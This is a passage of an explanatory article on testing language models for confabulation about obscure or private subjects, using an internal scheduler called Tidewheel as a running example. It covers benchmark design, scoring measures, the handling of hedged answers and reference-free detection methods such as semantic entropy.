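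This is good evidence that the same models and questions cause trouble in both cases, but it does not show that the rates are equal. If a model always abstained half as often on rare names as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect, but a tester who assumed equal rates would expect twice as many abstentions on rare names as there were. The correlation may be lower for common names partly because most models seldom abstained on them, which left little variation.

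A model may also know something about a rare name. Abstaining may then withhold a correct answer about a rare disease, though it is always acceptable when the name is invented. This matters more for the strongest models, which have stored most rare Wikipedia facts, whereas PhantomBench's correlation comes mainly from much smaller models. A rare-disease charity checking how well a current model serves its members should therefore also ask about real rare diseases.

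Invented names are a closer match for private subjects in one way. A model has no more information about Tidewheel than about "entermolecule chemistry", and a search of Dolma would presumably find neither. But Tidewheel exists, so the reply that there is no such thing, which PhantomBench credits, would misinform an employee who asked about it. "I have no information about it" is a good answer in both cases. A tester interested in private subjects should therefore count denials that the subject exists separately from admissions of ignorance.

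Web search also changes the test. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain on invented names when a search finds nothing. A search for a real but obscure term may return a few pages, so the chatbot no longer has an empty result as a clue, even if the pages don't answer the question. Testers should record whether search was on, and turn it off if they want to measure the model alone.

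### Questions from unpublished documents

A firm that owns private documents can write questions with real answers. It can then measure how often a model's typical guess happens to be right, which is impossible with invented names. For example, a company with 50 internal tools could ask how each one retries failed requests and count how often "exponential backoff" is correct.

The main difficulty is telling a correct guess from knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* gave 36 models a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field. A reply earned credit only if it gave a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the description. As a check, the researchers also asked about fictional subjects. Fictional people and tools scored 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but fictional papers scored 0.06 because their descriptive titles made guessing easier.

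A test of Tidewheel could adapt this as follows:

1. Choose facts from settings files, manuals and incident reports, and confirm with the people who maintain Tidewheel that they are current and have never been public.
2. Before running the test, ask someone who knows schedulers but not Tidewheel to write down the answer they would guess. Sort the questions into those where the guess is right and those where it is wrong.
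3. Ask the model each question without any documents.
4. Ask again with an invented scheduler's name in place of Tidewheel, and mark the replies against Tidewheel's answers.
5. Ask a third time with the relevant page included in the prompt, to check that the question is clear and the page answers it.

The fourth step shows how much of the score comes from guessing. Suppose the model gives the correct value for 22 of 100 questions about Tidewheel, and for 21 when an invented name replaces "Tidewheel". A one-question difference is no evidence that the model has learned anything about Tidewheel. A large difference would suggest that some of the facts had become public, or that the name itself hints at the answers.

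The most useful questions are those where the typical answer is wrong. If Tidewheel retries a job every 11 minutes, up to seven times, a confident reply of "exponential backoff with three attempts" shows that the model is describing a typical tool. Including only such questions would exaggerate the danger, so the firm should also report how often the typical answer is wrong for its tools.

The judge should mark replies against the answer key alone, since it has no other way to check them. A firm also has to decide where to run the test, because sending the questions to an outside provider discloses part of its material and sending the key to an outside judge discloses the rest. Employees can mark a hundred replies by hand to avoid sending out the key. The firm can also keep some questions unused in case the first set becomes public.

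Writing questions by hand is slow, but a program can produce them from structured data. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For each randomly chosen subject, their program picked three facts and asked for an overview that included them. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. A firm could do something similar with its list of internal tools and their settings.

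KGHaluBench checks each reply in two stages. The first compares the reply with a description of the subject to see whether the model is describing the right thing. The second checks each of the three facts. Agreement with human judgement was 79% for the first stage and 88% for the second. Separating the stages helps show whether a model has mistaken the subject or only got a detail wrong. But the first stage relies on similar meaning and shared words, so a generic description of an actor might pass. This risk would be greater for internal tools, because a generic description of a scheduler fits most schedulers.

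### How to count the results

Once a test includes questions that a model can answer correctly, the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Three common measures are:

- accuracy = right / all questions = 40 / 100 = 40%
- wrong answers among those not answered correctly = wrong / (wrong + abstained) = 30 / 60 = 50%
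- error among attempted answers = wrong / (right + wrong) = 30 / 70 = 43%

The second measure is the "hallucination rate" from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. It shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Readers often mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false.

Each measure can mislead, as three other invented models show.

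| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong among those not answered correctly | Error among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Never abstains | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Knows more | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| Rarely answers | 5 | 1 | 94 | 5% | 1% | 17% |

The first two models have the same accuracy, although the second gives twice as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate makes the better-informed model look worse than the original, even though both give 30 wrong answers, because the better-informed model has fewer questions left to abstain on. The model that rarely answers looks best on both measures of error, though few people would want to use it.

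This last case has occurred in practice. In an earlier version of its ranking, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, the lowest of any model. A model with only about a billion weights can know few of the answers, so it presumably declined to answer nearly all the other questions.

No specific answer about an invented name can be right, so accuracy is always zero and every attempted answer is an error. The only informative measure is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which equals PhantomBench's hallucination rate.

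None of the three measures shows over-refusal. To estimate it, a tester can repeat the 30 questions the model abstained on and require an answer. If the model gets 12 right, some of its abstentions may have been unnecessary. The tester should subtract the number the model would get right by guessing, estimated for example with the invented-name comparison described for Tidewheel.

Some tests combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. KGHaluBench gives one point for each correct fact, up to three, and one point for abstaining. If a reply passes the first stage, answering scores more on average than abstaining when each fact has more than a one in three chance of being right. This is the same break-even reasoning as with penalties for wrong answers, and it still rewards fairly weak guesses. Because each run uses different questions, Robertson and colleagues also adjust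 accuracy for difficulty:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Q is the average complexity of the three requested facts, P is the subject's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply difficulty changes with the gap between Q and P.

Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. In the original example, the 50% figure comes from only 60 questions, so its 95% margin is about 13 percentage points either way. Questions about the same tool may share a cause of error, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The simplest safeguard is to publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so readers can calculate any of these measures.

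### Where current models stand

AA-Omniscience shows how recent models behave when they lack an answer. Its current version has 3,000 open questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, according to Artificial Analysis, and the models answer without tools. The questions have known answers, so the benchmark tests difficult facts rather than private subjects.

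Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score from −100 to 100. The published figures are consistent with subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which would give the original example above a score of 40 − 30 = 10.

The table shows four leading models from the October results. The effort setting, in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before answering. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

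| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | About 69% | About 22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | About 65% | 50% | About 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | About 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | About 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gives about 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancelled three right ones, Fable would score about 2 and Argon about 42. Someone who can easily check the answers may still prefer Fable.

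OpenAI's latest models guess more often than either Gemini model. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% at the same setting. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more wrong answers, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to get wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's.

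The best scores have risen a great deal in a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a newer set of questions. The change of questions doesn't explain the improvement, because it removed those that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

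A hallucination rate is only useful with the exact model name, the effort setting and the version of the test. News reports have confused the Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon's rate at 11%, second to Argon's 4%. But Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a figure that matches Argon's, and the headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes as a separate model with four effort levels, up to "xhigh".

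## How to judge a hedged guess

Researchers disagree about how to score a hedged guess, so the same reply can count against a model in one test and not in another. Testers also need to judge the hedge itself, because "likely" can match the model's confidence and still mislead the reader.

### One reply, three verdicts

Suppose a model replies, "I'm not sure, but Tidewheel might make three attempts."

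Lu and colleagues would call this a hallucination. Their instructions for marking answers about invented subjects include a similar example, "I am not sure, but his name might be John". Under these instructions, a specific guess counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be correct. This rule suits invented subjects because no guess about them can be right.

Kim and colleagues generally use "hallucination" for confident errors, because a reader who sees "I'm not sure" knows to check. They would normally class a hedged wrong guess as expressed uncertainty. But if the model answers the question correctly when it is reworded, they count the error as a hallucination despite the hedge.

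Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, fail an answer if it contradicts the reference answer or contains a false detail specific enough to check. Vague and non-committal answers pass, including "I am not sure" on its own. A wrong number fails even when hedged, because automated judges are instructed to check for a conflict with the reference before they check for uncertainty.

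| Rule | Verdict if Tidewheel makes seven attempts | Verdict if it makes three |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, for subjects a model cannot know | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues | Expressed uncertainty | Correct |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Lu and colleagues' rule tests whether a model commits to an answer without the information to support it. Kim and colleagues' rule tests whether the reply warns the reader, and Valjakka and colleagues' rule tests whether the reply contains something false. The sentence "Tidewheel likely makes three attempts" is harder to classify because a tester must first decide whether "likely" counts as a warning.

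Testers can avoid most of this trouble by recording four things separately: whether the reply gives a specific value, whether that value is correct, how strongly the reply hedges it, and whether the reply states that the model has no information about the subject. Others can then apply whichever rule they prefer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a chatbot benchmark from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, similarly scores factual accuracy separately from transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty. Several chatbots it tested presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, extending information beyond the cases it covered, as the sentence about Tidewheel did.

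### How much the rule matters

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much a marking rule can change the results. Three small open models each answered the same 300 questions, giving 900 answers. One person labelled them all, and a second labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first 90% of the time. Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions.

Under one instruction, the judges had to flag anything that the short reference answer did not support. GPT-5.4 then flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had passed. Many answers contained true details that the reference left out. When the judges had to flag only contradictions and false specific details, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers, but it missed 17 hallucinations, up from none.

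Other judges reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, with 28 false alarms under the first instruction and 24 under the second. Llama-3-8B became too lenient and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Further tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the rule caused the difference, not the length or structure of the instructions.

The study doesn't report hedged answers separately, so it can't show how reliably judges handle them. A tester who uses an automated judge should specify how it should treat a hedged value, then check the judge's labels on a sample of hedged replies.

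### Three standards for "likely"

A hedge can meet any of three standards without meeting the others:

- It is **faithful** if its strength matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Researchers often estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.
- It is **calibrated** if claims with that hedge prove true as often as the hedge implies.
- It is **clear about its basis** if the reader can tell whether the model has information about the particular case or is relying on what is typical of the category.

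Suppose a model says "likely" about 100 claims on software tools, some public and some in-house, and 35 of the claims are true. To judge calibration, a tester needs a number for "likely". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes such numbers from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". If we assume for this example that "likely" means 70%, the hedge is badly calibrated, because readers will expect twice as many true claims as there are.

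The 35 true claims don't show whether the hedge is faithful. That depends on how consistently the model gives the same answers.

| How often the model repeats its answer | Is "likely" faithful? | A more faithful wording |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times in 20 (35%) | No, it overstates the model's confidence | "Possibly" |
| 14 times in 20 (70%) | Yes | "Likely" |
| 19 times in 20 (95%) | No, it understates the model's confidence | "Almost certainly" |

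If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time, a faithful hedge would be even further from the truth than "likely" is. This could easily happen with schema-driven guesses, because a model may give the same typical value for every unfamiliar scheduler.

In this example, the model could become perfectly calibrated simply by putting "there is a 35% chance that" before each of the 100 claims. But suppose it learned 20 of the claims from public manuals, and 19 of those are true. It guessed the other 80 from the category, and 16 of those are true. "A 35% chance" is then far too low for the claims from manuals (95% true) and too high for the guesses (20% true).

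A hedge that states its basis would separate the two groups. For a public tool, the model could name the manual. For Tidewheel, it could say that it has no information and describe schedulers in general. That description can still be wrong, so the model's confidence in it still needs to be calibrated.

### How models hedge when they are wrong

Sadi and colleagues studied the hedges that models produce without being asked. They put 142 questions to five models, once with each question's key reference and once without it. The models were two versions of Gemma and one model each from the gpt-oss, Qwen and Nemotron families. Two of the researchers marked the 1,420 replies for correctness and wording, without seeing which model had written them.

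Removing the reference raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the wording gave little sign of the extra risk. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers on the stripped questions and 22.3% on the full ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

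Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong one is hedged 22% of the time (0.247 × 0.889), and only the right one 8% of the time (0.753 × 0.111). The other 70% are ties, so the AUROC is roughly 0.22 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who used three levels of certainty instead of two, got 0.56.

The hedges carried some information, since wrong answers contained them more than twice as often as correct ones, but they were too rare to help with most answers. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the researchers did not count "likely" as a hedge. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so many of the errors may have been repeated misconceptions rather than details invented to fill gaps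 in knowledge.

Raters can agree closely while following the same wrong rule. The study's two raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the answers they both marked, yet both had wrongly marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers. The researchers found this in a later check and changed 247 labels.

### The case for faithful uncertainty

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should pursue faithful hedging as well as fewer errors. They think models have improved on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing facts they have learned from facts they haven't. They call models' weakness at making this distinction the discrimination gap.

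Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The model that attaches "a 35% chance" to every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. In the research that Yona and colleagues review, confidence measures usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85.

They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. If the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is low, it can reduce its error rate to 5%, but only by withholding 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would then give about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones, instead of 75 right and 25 wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95.

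Hedging lets a model give uncertain answers that it would otherwise withhold. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 60 will be correct. Stating them all plainly gives the reader about 40 confident errors, while abstaining withholds the 60 correct answers. Hedging them all gives the reader the correct answers and a reason to check all 100.

Yona and colleagues also think faithfulness is a more achievable goal than accuracy. A model can report that it might give a different answer next time without having to determine whether its current answer is true. They concede that hedging everything would be useless, and that a model might learn to imitate caution, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

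Yona and colleagues conjecture, based on what existing methods achieve, that the discrimination gap may be hard to close. Some researchers believe that models contain better signals of truth that nobody has yet learned to read, but Yona and colleagues doubt that such signals cover every rare fact. No model in their chart of older models has both high accuracy and few errors, though newer models may have come closer. In the October results for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gave only about 5 wrong answers for every 58 right ones. We can't tell from that result how many right answers it withheld, and it could be many.

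For private subjects, faithful uncertainty has a more basic limit, which is that it leaves consistent errors in place. If a model would give the answer "exponential backoff" every time, it can state this about Tidewheel without a hedge and still be faithful, even if that answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes", which developers can fix only by giving the model more knowledge.

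They come closer to a solution when they discuss the reasons for uncertainty. They argue that a single confidence score is not enough, because a model may be unsure what the user meant or may lack the relevant knowledge, and the two cases call for different wording. They don't separate knowledge of a category from knowledge of a particular thing, but their reasoning applies there too. A user learns more from "I know how schedulers usually work but have no information about yours" than from "likely", because the longer statement specifies what the model doesn't know.

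### Can a prompt make hedges more faithful?

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. They split each reply into separate claims and had another model score how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate intrinsic confidence, they sampled 20 more replies and measured how far these supported the claim. The faithfulness of a reply is

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

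For example, "Tidewheel is a job scheduler that probably makes three attempts" contains two claims. Suppose the first scores 1.0 for both decisiveness and confidence, and the second scores 0.7 for decisiveness and 0.3 for confidence. Then F = 1 − (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8.

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions about uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each set of questions.

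MetaFaith gets better results with a longer instruction, which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On one set of trivia questions, this instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Examples of hedges without that claim raised it to 0.68–0.69, so they account for most of the gain. Across all tests, faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

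The experiments also show that faithfulness and calibration can conflict. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on the same trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

The automated decisiveness ratings behind MetaFaith's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.67), and all the models it tested are now old. The scoring formula also ignores whether a claim is true, so a false claim gets full marks if the model repeats it every time and states it firmly.

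Liu and Cohan (2026) raise a further objection in a later study, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They considered whether models use hedges consistently but with a different meaning than people do. If so, a reader could learn how much confidence a particular model's "perhaps" indicates. Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

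These averages predicted the model's actual confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also tended to accompany similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set to another, but this was partly because the comparison included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

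They then tried a MetaFaith-style instruction on four models, and the hedges became less distinct in all four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of confidence between hedges, relative to its average, fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This suggests that the instruction won't get a model to use "probably" and "possibly" for different degrees of doubt. It doesn't contradict the gains in MetaFaith, which were measured by comparing confidence with how decisive the words sound to people. A reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but should be wary of reading much into which word it chooses.

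### How readers respond

Well-placed hedges can change what people do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to only the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of these turns, compared with 59% without hedges. They accepted correct turns about as often as before (74%, compared with 79%).

No real model can place its hedges so precisely. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. People accepted 41% of the flagged errors, down from 57%, and their acceptance of correct turns fell by about 18 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant, and with so few turns the study could easily have missed a real effect. If both drops are real, poorly placed hedges reduce people's acceptance of right answers about as much as their acceptance of wrong ones.

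Yona and colleagues acknowledge the commercial objection that users may prefer decisive answers and take constant hedging for incompetence. They reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without weakening the whole answer. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, MetaFaith's replies won 83% of comparisons against replies produced with a simple instruction to express uncertainty. This result favours better hedging over basic hedging, but it doesn't show whether people prefer a hedged answer to an unhedged one.

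These experiments also don't show whether readers notice what a claim is based on. Researchers could test this by giving some employees "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff" and others "I have no information about Tidewheel, but many schedulers use exponential backoff", then counting how many in each group check the settings before changing anything.

### What developers ask of their models

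Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its confidence and reasoning. Read broadly, this would include saying when a guess is based on what is typical of the subject's category. The constitution also forbids Claude to deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements. A confabulated claim marked "likely" can also create a false impression, but without intent to deceive.

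OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was more specific about guesses in its first version, from May 2024. It ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged guess is better than no answer if it is right and worse if it is wrong. The ranking doesn't include the size of the gain or loss, so we can't use it to work out how probable a guess must be to be worth making. If the gain and loss were equal, a guess would need more than a 50% chance of being right, and the claims in the example with 35 true claims in 100 wouldn't meet that threshold.

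The same version recommended "I don't know" for a model with no leading guess, and phrases such as "I think" for one whose leading guess could well be wrong. This advice misses schema-driven confabulation, because the category nearly always supplies a leading guess. "I think Tidewheel uses exponential backoff" would follow the recommendation without showing where the guess came from. A 2025 version added a more useful test, which is to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. An employee about to rerun a failed payment job would act differently if she knew the model had no information about Tidewheel.

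## How to detect a confabulated answer without a reference

Most people who receive a doubtful answer have no correct answer to compare it with. They can ask the model again, ask other models or, with access to the weights, examine the original model's hidden states. These checks can expose a poorly supported answer, but they work less well on schema-driven guesses than on random ones, because a model may give the same typical answer every time.

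### Semantic entropy

The best-known check relies on the idea that a model without the relevant fact will answer differently each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turned this idea into a procedure in 2024:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes these judgements.
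3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum covers all groups. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version, which also uses the model's token probabilities, performs about equally well.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different birthdays for a stranger | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |
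| Tidewheel makes "three attempts" nine times and "five attempts" once | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Tidewheel uses "exponential backoff" ten times | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

The birthdays get the highest score possible for ten answers, so any sensible threshold would flag them. The claim about three attempts would probably pass, although the model has no more information about Tidewheel than about the stranger. A model that had read Tidewheel's manual and made one slip in ten answers would also score 0.33. A strong schema can therefore make baseless answers as consistent as informed ones.

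Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. The tests used older models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The researchers designed the method for arbitrary errors and warned that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

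Grouping can also go wrong. When the model gave a television service's launch date as "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty. Refusals cause the opposite problem, since ten replies of "I don't know" form one group and get an uncertainty score of 0. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with a related entropy measure, on which honest refusals look like confident facts. A tester should therefore set refusals aside before calculating the score.

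### When the model repeats its mistake

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how common repeated errors are. They asked four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, the same factual questions three times and examined the questions on which all three answers were wrong. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" every time, but he plays football. The model may have guessed from the Japanese-sounding name, since baseball is popular in Japan, but the researchers did not test this.

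At least two of the three wrong answers agreed on 59–77% of these questions for three of the models, and on 16–30% for the fourth. Disagreement between the answers separated varying errors from correct answers well (AUROC 0.80–0.96) but failed to separate repeated errors from them (0.34–0.55). Much of this gap arises because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. They therefore tried two other measures of how much the full replies differed. Repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and set of questions, with AUROC lower by 0.08 to 0.29.

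Sampling settings also affect the result. *HACK*, a 2025 study of errors that models make with certainty, found more of these errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Temperature controls how random each token choice is, so a low setting can hide a model's uncertainty.

Stronger models may also repeat their mistakes more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 students who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science questions 50 times each. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. These results show that self-agreement can be a poor reason to trust an answer, though the figures don't carry over directly to a question about Tidewheel because the science questions had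 four options and tested reasoning as well as recall.

Long answers cause a further problem, because each sentence depends on the text before it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the semantic entropy of false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. If a model has already written that Tidewheel has a dead-letter queue, it may describe the queue's settings with little sign of doubt.

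### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues developed a test that shows which kinds of error a detector catches. The tester asks a question, then asks about ten paraphrases of it that add no hints, and also varies the instructions and the sampling settings. If the model answers the original question wrongly, the question falls into one of three classes:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the correct answer to at least one variant.
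- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never gives the correct answer, but admits doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer every time and never admits doubt.

The tester needs the correct answer to assign these classes, so the test can't check a model's answer when the correct one is unknown. It is mainly used to evaluate detectors and corrections. Kim and colleagues also recommend running it before adding documents or search, because if the model already has the fact, rewording the question takes less effort.

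Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same classes as 30 (κ of about 0.8). The share of confabulations is still an upper limit, because the model might answer an eleventh paraphrase correctly.

A lucky guess can make a confabulation look like a semantic illusion. If a model has an independent 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For the typical semantic illusion in the study, the model answered only 13–17% of the paraphrases correctly. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases gave away almost nothing about the answer, but this check doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

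They used this test to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on trivia and other factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They assigned the classes twice, once with instructions that only asked for a short answer, and once with an added invitation to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The detectors received only the original question both times. The table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure is without the invitation and the second is with it.

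| Class | Share of wrong answers | Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | Errors missed | Detected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% → 4% | 0.54 → 0.42 | 34.2% → 50.4% | 3.9% → 2.2% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% → 64% | 0.43 → 0.42 | 35.6% → 35.9% | 29.5% → 30.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% → 32% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 22.9% → 30.8% | 0.0% → 0.4% |

The detectors gave expressed uncertainty the highest scores and missed it least often. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because they don't count admitted doubt as hallucination. But they class a question as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under any of the tested instructions, so the reply that a detector scored may have sounded confident.

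Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot. The detection results clearly support this only with the invitation, when the methods missed 50.4% of confabulations. Without it, they missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions. The 50.4% also covers only the few confabulations that remained after the invitation, and it varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points). The difference is clearer for correction. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

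Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read a model's internal states were the best at detecting confabulations, and those that relied on uncertainty stated in the reply were the worst. The internal-state methods also detected more confabulations than semantic illusions. The comparison included only four internal-state methods and two stated-uncertainty methods, with one method in both groups, so a single good or bad method could have strongly affected the results.

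For someone without a reference, the most useful result may be that inviting the model to say "I don't know" moved roughly nine in ten confabulations into another class, nearly all into expressed uncertainty. A user can ask again with that invitation and treat the earlier answer as a guess if the model now expresses doubt. The study classified only questions that the model had answered wrongly, so it does not show how often the same invitation makes a model retract a correct answer.

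### Answers a model has but fails to give

A semantic illusion suggests that the model had the fact and failed to retrieve it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such facts in the hidden states of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They asked each model 500 questions about people, places and works, and for each error they tried to decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers. They counted the token as readable if it scored higher than all the comparison answers, which were up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces.

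The correct token was readable from the hidden states in 23% to 43% of errors, depending on the model and which of three decoding methods was used. A control trained on random labels found the correct token in 10–15% of errors. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of errors, so the result depends heavily on the decoding method.

The wording of the prompt affected whether the model gave an answer it could retrieve. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that the model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. When they copied hidden states from late in the network in the successful run into the failed one, the correct first token ranked first in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the hidden states came from a different question.

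Directly strengthening the final signal for the correct token fixed the first token in 83–92% of errors, but the whole answer was correct in only about 30–38%. Errors with a readable correct token were no easier to fix than the others. The edit also requires the correct answer, so it can't be used when that answer is unknown.

These results give a user asking about a rare disease a reason to try another wording before concluding that the model lacks the fact, but they give no such reason for Tidewheel. A decoding method might still rank "three attempts" above other numbers in the hidden states, simply because three is typical. The same effect could explain some of the readable answers in the study, since a common answer may rank above rarer ones even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

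### Probes on hidden states

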